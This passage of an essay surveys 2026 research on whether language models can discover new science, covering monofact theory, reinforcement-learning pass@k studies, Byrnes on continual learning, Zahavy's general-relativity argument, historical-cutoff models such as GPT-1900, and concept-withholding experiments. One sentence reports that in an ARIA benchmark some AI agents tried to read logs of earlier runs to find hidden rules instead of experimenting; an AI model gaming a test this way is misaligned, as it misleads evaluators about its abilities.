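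Demski also doubted that models could reach even the deductive closure. A model could discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, like a good textbook, but it made basic mistakes when a question departed from the usual examples. When it tried to prove new theorems, it usually assumed what it was meant to prove. The proofs of 2026 show that this second complaint no longer holds, and they remove much of the reason to doubt that models can make long, original deductions.

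### Discoveries and facts seen only once

A model's new truths, inventions and errors must all come from the part of its output that does not repeat the training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ask what determines how much of this output is true.

The argument starts from a 1953 statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 12 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is then about 12%. If every species had been seen many times, a new one would be unlikely. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this rule to explain why language models state falsehoods. A model whose probabilities match the world's should produce unseen statements about as often as its data contain *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly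 once. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that nearly all are false. Under these assumptions, discovery is practically impossible.

Uzunoglu and colleagues drop this assumption for part of the unseen statements. They suppose that there is a frontier of plausible conjectures, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, given the data. Beyond it are the arbitrary statements, nearly all of them false. Let $\mu$ be the share of monofacts in the training data and $\rho$ the share of the model's unseen output that goes to arbitrary statements. If we leave out the terms for sampling error and for badly matched probabilities, their two main theorems say that

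$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\mu \;\le\; \text{expected probability of a discovery} \;\le\; \beta\,\mu.$$

For example, suppose that 20% of the data are monofacts, conjectures at the frontier have a 30% to 50% chance of being true, and 40% of the unseen output is arbitrary. Then 3.6% to 10% of what the model writes should be discoveries. It can't make these without also making mistakes. If each conjecture has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces one falsehood for every discovery at the frontier, and if the chance is 10%, it produces nine.

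To test the theory, the researchers trained two open models to propose materials. Each model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and an anonymous version of the crystal structure, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models had finished learning from general text by August 2024. The researchers built training sets of equal size and varied the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%.

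More monofacts led to more discoveries in both models. With 16 attempts per material, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials when its training data had no monofacts, 22.5% when half the examples were monofacts, and 27.8% when all were. Without the crystal structure it found fewer materials, but the gain was about the same. The trend also held when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed, and in a second task, predicting single edits to DNA sequences. It disappeared when they trained the model on the same materials data three or five times.

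About 72% of the test materials came from element combinations absent from the training sets, and all the test materials were newer than the data. Kimuya and colleagues would place them beyond the Novelty Horizon, where a model cannot perform reliably. A success rate of 28% in 16 attempts may not count as reliable, but it is far from the total collapse they predict.

These discoveries were formulas made of known elements, not new kinds of object. The theorems also assume a fixed, finite set of possible statements, and an ontological leap changes which statements are possible. They therefore limit how many new facts a model can find in a familiar language, but not how often it can extend that language.

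### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could take a model beyond human text, but only if it teaches the model to do something new. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

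Suppose a test has two problems, and the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of them in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

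Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but that the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

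Yue and colleagues took a set of school-level problems and read every correct answer to the ones that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning, which suggests that the base models were not just guessing. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on the reasoning of a stronger model, did add new abilities.

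Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think the total score hides real gains. In ordinary training, a model makes perhaps eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway, so more training on it cannot raise pass@256. It can only make the model's most common solutions more common, and the model may lose rare solutions to other problems as a result. In one run, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

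Chen and colleagues then followed individual problems. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar figures for a standard training method, with which the model gained 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% of those that the base model could solve.

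A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "new" abilities were probably ones the base model already had but didn't show in testing. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) attributes the losses to how training moves probability between problems, not to a fixed limit on what the base model can do.

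For new concepts, the effect of training that builds on its own results matters more. Suppose a solution needs two unusual ideas, and a model comes up with each independently in one of every 1,000 attempts. It will have both about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards the first idea alone until the model has it half the time, both will occur together about once in 2,000 attempts. No training step has added anything that previously had zero probability, but the model can now find a solution that it would in practice never have found.

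This only works if the first idea earns a reward by itself on some problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the hardest problems have no correct attempts to reward. The remedy is a curriculum, a planned series of training problems that makes the hard ones reachable. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems composed from existing ones improved pass@k for models of several sizes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists search and tool use as other methods that could widen a model's reach.

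These experiments show that training can extend what a model finds in practice, but most used preselected problems with known answers, and many of the models were small by the standards of 2026. Cantor had no such series of graded problems, and a system would have to set its own to invent concepts as he did.

### Byrnes on continual learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, attributes the limit to the fixed weights of a trained model. He asks us to imagine a program that learns to play the video game Breakout from scratch by changing its weights over a million steps. A second network learns to predict the program's moves throughout this process. We then freeze the second network's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks it could copy the program at a given stage but could not go on improving as the program would, because it would have to reproduce a million steps of learning without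 changing its own weights.

An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do it, since its hypotheses would include the first program's learning algorithm, but a real network has a much narrower range of hypotheses. Byrnes draws the same conclusion about imitating people. A language model may be good at imitating someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory. But it cannot imitate the learning in between well enough to spend years building a field that its training data never described.

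Byrnes imagines a group of human geniuses in a data centre, sealed off from the world for a hundred years with a virtual reality to live in. He expects that they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with fixed weights would produce nothing of the kind, however long their context, because in his view they can use a set of unfamiliar, connected concepts fluently only if those concepts are in their weights. He expects that a model given a textbook on a wholly new science in its context could not understand, criticise and extend it.

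There is some evidence about much smaller cases. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models examples of the new rules in their context. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 87.7% of questions correctly with 512 examples and no explanation, and 83.7% with the rule in words and no examples. Most other models did better with the rule alone. GPT-5 learned the altered rule from context, without any change to its weights, though one altered rule is much less than a new science.

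Some critics replied that a model could write what it learns into a database. Byrnes regards this as storing information, which is different from gaining a new way of thinking. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a fifteen-year-old becomes a leading expert. Another critic pointed out that today's models learn from rewards as well as from imitation. Byrnes admitted he had been careless about the difference, but he believes a model with fixed weights cannot reproduce a long course of learning, however it was trained.

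The most serious reply is that the weights need not stay fixed. Models could work on a problem, train on their best ideas, and repeat. Byrnes agrees that this would be genuine continual learning, so his argument about imitation does not rule it out. He doubts it would work because he thinks a closed group of language models could not develop useful new concepts and add them to their own weights. The thought experiment does not independently support that prediction.

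When a commenter mentioned a mathematical system that improves by checking its proofs in Lean, Byrnes answered that people did mathematics for thousands of years without a proof checker. But they had other checks. Set theory won support because it was useful in analysis, long before computers could verify its proofs. A sealed group of models could also keep the concepts that help it solve other problems, if it could tell which ones they were.

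## General relativity as a test case for language models

Isaac Newton described gravity as a force that acts between masses across any distance. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, replaced this force with the curvature of space and time. Matter causes the curvature, and a falling body follows the straightest path through it. The theory changed what physicists understood gravity to be, and it has become a favourite example in arguments over what AI can invent. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) uses it to argue that language models are "structurally incapable" of such conceptual leaps. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, where Zahavy works, has proposed a direct test in which a model is trained on text that stops before Einstein's theory, to see whether it finds the theory.

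### From the falling observer to the field equations

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity assumes that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark commissioned a review of the theory, so Einstein checked whether each branch of physics fitted it, and found that electrodynamics already did but mechanics needed some changes. He also wanted to include observers who accelerate, and during this work he had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling freely from a roof feels no gravity.

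In a lift that accelerates upwards through empty space, the floor moves up to meet anything a passenger lets go of. To the passenger, all objects seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of, as they do on Earth.

In Newton's theory, a body's gravitational mass $m_g$ determines how hard gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass $m_i$ determines how strongly it resists acceleration. The body falls with acceleration $(m_g/m_i)\,g$, so all bodies fall alike only if the two masses are equal. Loránd Eötvös had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory has to treat this match as a coincidence. Einstein's *equivalence principle* removes the coincidence by treating uniform gravity and uniform acceleration as locally the same.

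Some consequences of the principle take only basic physics to derive. Suppose a lamp hangs from the ceiling of the accelerating lift, at height $h$ above the floor. Its light, travelling at speed $c$, takes about $h/c$ to reach the floor, which meanwhile gains an upward speed of $gh/c$. The Doppler effect therefore raises the frequency of the light received at the floor by the fraction $gh/c^2$. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, the same must happen in a tower on Earth, so a clock at the top runs faster than one at the bottom. For a tower 100 metres high, the difference is about one part in $10^{14}$.

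Einstein could not build a full theory from this with the mathematics he knew. In 1912 he turned to Marcel Grossmann, a friend and mathematician in Zurich. In flat space, Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between neighbouring points. In curved spacetime a more general rule replaces it,

$$ds^2 = \sum_{i,k} g_{ik}\, dx_i\, dx_k,$$

with ten independent numbers $g_{ik}$ that can vary from point to point. Grossmann identified the Riemann curvature tensor, which uses the changes in these numbers to measure how far a space departs from flatness. By summing some of its components he got a quantity very close to the one in the final theory.

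Any new equations had to reproduce Newton's law wherever gravity is weak and unchanging, and Grossmann concluded that these did not. He and Einstein wrongly expected a weak, unchanging field to leave space flat and affect only time, so they gave up the right mathematics. Their draft theory of 1913, known as the *Entwurf*, had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning.

Einstein defended the draft for two years. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not handle rotation, and he then found that his proof of its uniqueness was flawed. In November he went back to equations that work in any coordinates and sent the Prussian Academy a paper each week for four weeks, while the mathematician David Hilbert worked on the same problem. On 18 November he showed that his latest equations gave Mercury's orbit correctly. They were not yet the final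 ones, but in the empty space around the Sun the two versions agree. On 25 November he presented

$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{ik} R = -\kappa\, T_{ik}.$$

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and $T_{ik}$ on the right describes the energy and momentum of matter. The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of gravity.

### The argument in five premises

In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. A line jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, and logic then leads from the axioms to statements that experience can check. Zahavy argues that language models cannot make the jump:

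1. Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to learn from.
2. Einstein could not have deduced his axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
3. He therefore needed abduction, the step of proposing a new hypothesis.
4. His abduction came from imagined bodily experience, such as what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating lift.
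5. Language models learn from text and have no such experience to draw on.

Zahavy thinks a model could do much of the remaining work. Given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, it could plausibly derive the theory, and it might have caught the mistake about weak fields by testing which assumptions to drop. Zahavy proposes supplying the missing experience with world models, which simulate an environment that an AI can act in. With a good enough world model, an AI could cut the lift's cable in simulation and see what happens. The proposal covers only the physical sciences. Zahavy says mathematics also needs the jump, but would require a different kind of simulation to support it.

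### Whether Newton's theory gave anything to learn from

The first premise is right about observations. The only known anomaly was that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun drifts around the orbit slightly too fast. The unexplained drift is 43 arcseconds per century, or less than a ten-millionth of a full circle per orbit. Astronomers explained it by supposing that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury.

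General relativity gives the extra drift per orbit as

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)},$$

where $G$ is Newton's constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $a$ is half the length of the orbit and $e$ measures how elongated it is. Astronomers already knew all these quantities, so the formula has nothing to adjust, whereas Vulcan needs a mass and an orbit of its own. But a learner can only appreciate this once it has the theory. On the way there, Einstein's equations were much messier than Newton's, and Zahavy expects that a system looking for the shortest description of the data would have preferred Vulcan.

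A system can also predict well without finding the law behind its data. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different incorrect law for each system.

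Observations are not the only thing that can show a theory to be in trouble, however. Newton's theory obtains the gravitational potential $\varphi$ from the density of matter $\rho$ by the equation

$$\nabla^2 \varphi = 4\pi G \rho.$$

Newton's law of gravitation does not include time. Under this law, if the Sun suddenly moved, its pull on the Earth would change at once, although sunlight takes about eight minutes to get here. Special relativity, published in 1905, does not allow any influence to travel faster than light, so physicists could see that the two theories contradicted each other without making new observations.

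Zahavy concedes most of this, writing that a conflict between theories motivated Einstein and that an AI searching the literature could plausibly flag such a conflict, as it would flag a bug in a program. The first premise is then true only of systems that learn from nothing but prediction errors. A model that has read the physics journals could also use conflicts between theories.

Still, finding the contradiction does not show how to remove it. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström removed it in 1912 with a theory that kept spacetime flat and changed Newton's equation as little as possible. In a later version, all bodies even fell alike. The theory was sensible, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and predicted that gravity would not bend light. Einstein's theory required a much larger conceptual change, and the contradiction alone gave no reason to prefer it.

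### Where new axioms could come from

Einstein's axioms do not follow from Newton's, but a system can guess axioms, work out their consequences and drop the guesses that fail. Zahavy accepts that machines can do the last two steps, so the argument depends on machines being unable to guess the axioms.

Part of Einstein's guess, the move from Euclid's geometry to curved space, was already in published mathematics. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces with any number of dimensions in 1854, and by 1901 Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a full set of methods for calculating with them. Grossmann recognised that Einstein needed this work, and language models are good at that kind of search. To this extent, Einstein's theory resembles the AI proof about primitive sets, which also put a known tool to a new use.

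The library did not contain the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. That idea changed the meaning of older words, as Copernicus had changed the meaning of "planet". In Newton's physics, a person who falls off a roof accelerates while a person standing on the pavement is at rest. In Einstein's physics, the falling person moves freely, and the person on the pavement accelerates because the pavement keeps pushing them off the straightest path through spacetime.

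Einstein had to notice that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass needed explaining, reinterpret free fall, find the right geometry and correct the equations. A model might be good at some of these and bad at others. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* tests a formal version of the jump on small puzzles. It cites a reply to Zahavy in which Gangloff argues that the jump is not a single ability and that benchmarks should test its mechanisms separately.

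Zahavy also accepts that existing tests require some abduction. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver sees two to five pairs of grids, guesses the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Zahavy calls this an abductive leap, and language models now solve many of the puzzles. So the third premise does not distinguish people from models unless Einstein's kind of abduction was special, and the only reason Zahavy gives for thinking so is the role of the body.

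### Whether the jump needs a body

The evidence that nonverbal thinking played a role in general relativity is mostly Einstein's own testimony. He wrote about what he called his happiest thought around 1920, more than ten years after he had it, and on another occasion said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Even if he remembered correctly, his account only describes how one person arrived at the idea.

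There is a route to it that uses only algebra. In a uniform gravitational field, a body at height $x$, measured downwards, obeys $m_i\, \ddot{x} = m_g\, g$, where the two dots stand for acceleration. Now measure positions from a point that is itself falling, by setting $X = x - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$. The equation becomes

$$m_i\, \ddot{X} = (m_g - m_i)\, g,$$

and the right side is zero if the two masses are equal. One change of coordinates has removed gravity for every body at once. The same trick does not work for an electric field, because bodies differ in how much charge they carry for their mass.

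A corollary in Newton's *Principia* (1687) states that bodies undergoing the same acceleration in the same direction move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. For over two hundred years physicists treated it as a convenience for calculation. A model trained on their books would learn the corollary along with their view that it had no deeper significance, just as it would learn Saccheri's theorems along with his verdict on them. Learning that view is an obstacle, but giving the model a body would not obviously remove it, since the physicists who held the view had bodies.

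*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a public reply to Zahavy in which Zheng-Xin offers a different route to general relativity. The physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum theory. He started with a massless particle that carries gravity, as the photon carries light, and worked out how it must behave for the theory to be consistent. This derivation does not require anyone to imagine falling. It shows that there is more than one way to reach general relativity, but Einstein could not have used this one because it relies on quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915. Feynman also knew which equations he was looking for.

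Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body gives off more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit, so that the total would be infinite. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

$$E = h\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ is a new constant. At high frequencies a single unit costs more energy than a body at that temperature usually has to spare, which keeps the total finite. Planck called this "an act of desperation", and it involved no imagined bodily sensations.

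The example counts against the fourth premise, but Balani and Panda oversimplify the history. They say the infinite total forced Planck to change his assumptions. But Planck was mainly trying to justify a formula he had found to fit new measurements, and physicists only began to speak of an "ultraviolet catastrophe" about a decade later. His case is therefore weaker evidence that scientists revise their axioms without being prompted by data.

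Balani and Panda propose a different requirement from having a body: a system can produce a truly new axiom in physics only if it loses something physical when it is wrong, and loses more for larger errors. A language model with fixed weights uses the same energy for a true sentence as for a false one. They cite tests in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every familiar question but only 17% of questions that probably went beyond its training data, while its uncertainty about the next token was nearly the same for both sets.

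Those tests show that the model could not detect when a problem was beyond its abilities, which is a serious weakness in a scientist, but they do not show that the remedy has to be physical. A model that calculates an infinite energy can write the result into its context, where it affects everything the model does next, and reinforcement learning changes a model's weights according to whether its answers pass. Planck spent years of work on his failures, and there is no evidence that his brain used more energy when he was wrong. Balani and Panda have not yet tested whether a system with physical penalties for error would make better hypotheses.

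In *Abduction Without a Body*, Farmer (2026) accepts that bodily experience can produce new hypotheses but denies that it is always necessary. A change of representation can also produce them, as when a diagram reveals a pattern hidden in the equations. Farmer concentrates on what he calls *identity abduction*, the proposal that two structures from different fields are the same. To count, a proposal must not be in the prompt, must state exactly what corresponds to what, and must have a consequence that one can check independently after making the proposal. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an example, since it treats two kinds of mass as the same.

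Farmer's evidence is a session with Claude Fable 5 on 10 July 2026. He showed the model a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement left by a passing gravitational wave, and asked it to search the web for similar images that might suggest improvements. Claude found that one panel used the same drawing style as maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. It then proposed that the main equations of the two subjects were equivalent.

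In both subjects, one differentiates a function on a sphere twice to get a pattern of short line segments. Reversing the operation multiplies each component of the original function by a fixed number. For the component with $\ell$ as its degree of detail, that number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ell - 1)\,\ell\,(\ell + 1)(\ell + 2),$$

up to a constant that depends on conventions. It is 12 for $\ell = 2$ and 60 for $\ell = 3$, but zero for $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$, so both subjects lose the same two components. A numerical test recovered all the others almost exactly.

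Farmer acknowledges that the figure contained labels and equations, that the search strategy came from him, that he had already used the same model in the research, and that the checks took place in the same project as the proposal. The two fields are also more closely related than he suggests. Ezra Newman and Roger Penrose introduced the mathematics of such patterns in the 1960s for gravitational waves, and cosmologists later adopted it, so Claude may have been following a link that already existed in the literature. If the episode counts as abduction, it refutes the claim that abduction always needs a body. But matching two existing structures is a smaller step than introducing a new one, and Farmer does not expect his method to produce new physical mechanisms. He has designed a benchmark of thirty figures, some deliberately misleading, to test how reliably models can make such matches.

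### Models trained on text from before Einstein

An ordinary language model cannot be tested fairly on general relativity because it has read about the theory many times. Mossel's *The Refutability Gap* makes a similar complaint about AI discoveries in general, which is that outsiders cannot search the training data. Historical-cutoff models are meant to solve this problem.

Hassabis proposed his version at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to 张, he would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as a test of general intelligence. But Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore start with the idea that Zahavy thinks no language model could come up with. It would still have to find the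 geometry and the field equations, which took Einstein four years. To test whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle itself, the training text would have to stop before the end of 1907.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, sets out a more general procedure. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. The system can train on a dataset of all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and none from after it, and can consult that dataset again during the test. Keeping the choice from the developers would make it harder for them to prepare the system for one particular answer.

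Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has built a smaller version. He trained GPT-1900, also known as Machina Mirabilis, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to his page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then trained the model on more physics text, on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning on experimental results that contradict nineteenth-century physics, including the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. The model had to reason about why the physics it had learned failed to explain these results. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

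In the photoelectric effect, light releases electrons from a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, as it would if light were simply a wave. The energy of each electron depends instead on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light as separate packets, each with energy $h\nu$. 张 reports that when Hla described the effect to the model, it once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea, but the model did not develop it. Hla also gave it the thought experiment with the lift. Most of its attempts failed, and it usually imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

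Hla has also built a sister model, *GPT-1905*, with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. Its training data includes Planck's early work but nothing about special relativity, so it too would have to develop special relativity before it could reach general relativity. The largest of these models is talkie, by Nick Levine and colleagues. *Introducing talkie* reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Because that text covers Einstein's theory, its developers want to see whether talkie can anticipate science from after 1930.

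### Why the results are hard to interpret

A cutoff keeps out later text only if the documents are dated correctly. Libraries record some dates wrongly, and a scan of an old book can include a modern introduction. 张 reports that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Even a tiny leak can matter. If 0.001% of GPT-1900's text came from later years, that would be 220,000 tokens, enough for a couple of popular books on relativity.

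Information can also leak during the test. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. When logs from earlier runs were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of experimenting.

The prompts are a larger problem for Hla's model. Einstein had to decide for himself that the equality of the two masses was important and that an accelerating lift was a good way to think about it. A model that receives the lift in its prompt already has much of the discovery. Training on contradictions provides more general help, because the model learns that the old physics is wrong and which experiments show it. A physicist in 1899 had to choose among thousands of odd results, most of which turned out not to matter.

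Failures are just as hard to interpret, because these models were trained on so little text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900 and almost 60 times as many as talkie. A modern model with as little training as GPT-1900 would also be bad at physics. The historical models also learned from English, while Einstein and Grossmann wrote in German, and Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita published their methods in French, so much of what Einstein relied on may be missing from the training data. Adding other languages would help, but the amount of text printed before 1907 is limited.

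Finally, the people who grade the answers already know which theory succeeded. The phrase about independent pulses stands out today because of what Einstein wrote about light in 1905. But Newton had thought that light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length as a mistake, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. If a model gives a thousand answers and one in 500 resembles modern physics by accident, a grader will find about two impressive ones, but the grader, not the model, will have picked them out. Hindsight can also make grading too harsh. A model that proposed Nordström's theory from the literature of 1911 would have done excellent physics, but a grader looking for general relativity might mark it as a failure. In a fairer test, the model would choose its own best answer and derive a number from it, such as the rate at which Mercury's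 orbit drifts, before anyone who knows the result had seen its answers.

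## Experiments that withhold a concept from a model

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulties with historical text by withholding something much smaller than general relativity. Someone who generates 10,000 sums by computer can make sure that none adds zero, and can mark the answers without hindsight about which theory succeeded. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 take this approach. They withhold very different things, and their results range from complete failure to almost complete success.

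### A number missing from arithmetic

Zeng and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, with two to four single digits on the left. They held out every sum with a zero on the left, such as 2 + 6 + 0, or an answer of zero, such as 3 − 3, and used these as the test. The symbol 0 still appeared as the last digit of answers like 10, and made up 2.5% of the symbols that the models learned to write. This put the models in much the same position as Babylonian scribes, who had a mark for an empty place in a written number but did not treat zero as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta treated it as one in 628.

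The remaining sums contain enough information to work out what is missing. Since 3 − 2 is 1 and 3 − 4 is −1, the answer to 3 − 3 ought to be a number between them. The answers 10, 11 and 12 even suggest how to write it, because 0 comes before 1 in their last digits.

None of the models learned this. The largest in the main experiment had 124 million parameters, as many as the original small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. During 50,000 steps of training, the models got no better at sums with zero, even after their accuracy on other sums had levelled off. In one run, when the answer should have been 0, 59% of the errors were −1 and 12% were 1, so most of the wrong answers were at least close to the right one. When the zero was in the sum itself, most of the errors matched the result of reading the 0 as a 4 or a 5. For example, reading the 0 as a 4 in 2 + 6 + 0 gives 12.

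A few examples containing zero helped a lot. When Zeng and colleagues mixed 64 sums with zero into the 10,000, a model that had first learned from ordinary text got over 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. Learning from text first reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5% on average. This fits Carey's view that words can act as placeholders for new concepts. But learning from text might help a model learn any unfamiliar digit faster, and they measured the reduction only for zero.

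They also tested whether models could infer other missing digits without any examples. The middle digits were the easiest, and 0 and 9 were the hardest. In base 8, where the highest digit is 7, the hardest were 0 and 7. This is probably because a network can place a missing 5 between 4 and 6, while a digit at either end of the range has a neighbor on only one side. Part of the difficulty with zero therefore comes from its position rather than from the idea of nothing.

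Two larger models, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, each with about a billion parameters, also failed. Their training data had covered zero many times, so the researchers gave them new symbols for every digit and sign. These models therefore failed to connect a concept they had already encountered to an unfamiliar symbol. All the models also had to answer immediately, in at most four symbols, which left no room to reason about the gap between 1 and −1. The experiment shows that this kind of training does not produce zero by itself, but a model that can reason before answering has a much better chance.

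### Elements that the data do not show

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* tests whether models can complete a partly described structure, and most of the models could reason in writing first. Category theory provides default completions called Kan extensions, which build the missing part from the observed parts alone. The test adds requirements that rule these defaults out and leave exactly one correct answer, apart from the choice of names.

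The smallest puzzle describes a signal pipeline with three stages. The first and last stages each have one state, and the middle stage is hidden. The signal from the first stage arrives at some middle state, which we can call $p$. A step with the made-up name "fen" rearranges the middle states under three rules:

- Fen leaves $p$ where it is.
- Fen does not affect what comes out at the last stage.
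- Doing fen twice puts every state back where it started.

The puzzle requires that fen move something and that the middle stage have at most three states. The default answer, that $p$ is the only middle state and fen does nothing, agrees with every observation but violates the first requirement.

Suppose fen moves $q$ to $r$. Doing fen again must put $q$ back, so fen also moves $r$ to $q$. Neither $q$ nor $r$ can be $p$, because fen leaves $p$ in place. The middle stage therefore needs at least three states, which is the most the limit allows. In the only solution, fen leaves $p$ in place and swaps $q$ and $r$, although neither $q$ nor $r$ appears in any observation.

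A random guess would sometimes solve a puzzle this small. The answer format allows up to four middle states. If we ignore the two extra requirements, there are $1 + 2 + 6 + 16 = 25$ possible tables for one, two, three and four states. Three of them are correct, because any of three labels can serve as $p$, so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time. Longer puzzles chain several such stages together, and a random guess at the longest would succeed less than once in a billion attempts.

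GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 159 of 162 puzzles in the main trials, where extra requirements ruled out the default answer. Without those requirements, the same models gave the default in 106 of 108 trials. They also passed all 54 control trials, in which the requirements called for the default. The models therefore tended strongly towards the default but gave it up when it broke a requirement. Across all fourteen models in the study, only one of 13,300 answers repeated an excluded default.

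This is good evidence against the idea that a language model must give the most natural continuation of its data, but much weaker evidence of invention. A simple program can solve the smaller puzzles by trying every possible table, in about two seconds at most. The requirement that fen move something also gives the model much of the discovery. It is a little like telling Cardano that minus one has a square root and asking only for the rules of multiplication. Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make such leaps is largely about where the requirement comes from, and the researchers accept that their test does not cover this.

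They also describe a harder test that they have not yet run. If the limit rises to four middle states, two structures satisfy the requirements, the earlier one and one with an extra state that also stays put. Suppose a solver chooses the second and then learns that only one state can stay put. The solver can't repair that answer by adding to it and has to change it, as Einstein had to abandon his draft theory of 1913.

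### When the practised method fails

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) withheld methods instead of objects. They generated mathematics problems from 40 templates and tested three kinds of generalisation, named after Boden's types of creativity. An exploratory problem is a harder version of one the model has practised, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising with eight sides. A compositional problem combines two skills that the model practised separately. For example, a model that has practised finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials might have to find the greatest common divisor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$, which is $x^2 + 1$.

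A transformative problem looks familiar, but the practised method fails or takes far too long. In one case, the model practises solving polynomial equations by listing the fractions that could be solutions and trying each. It then has to solve

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x = 4,$$

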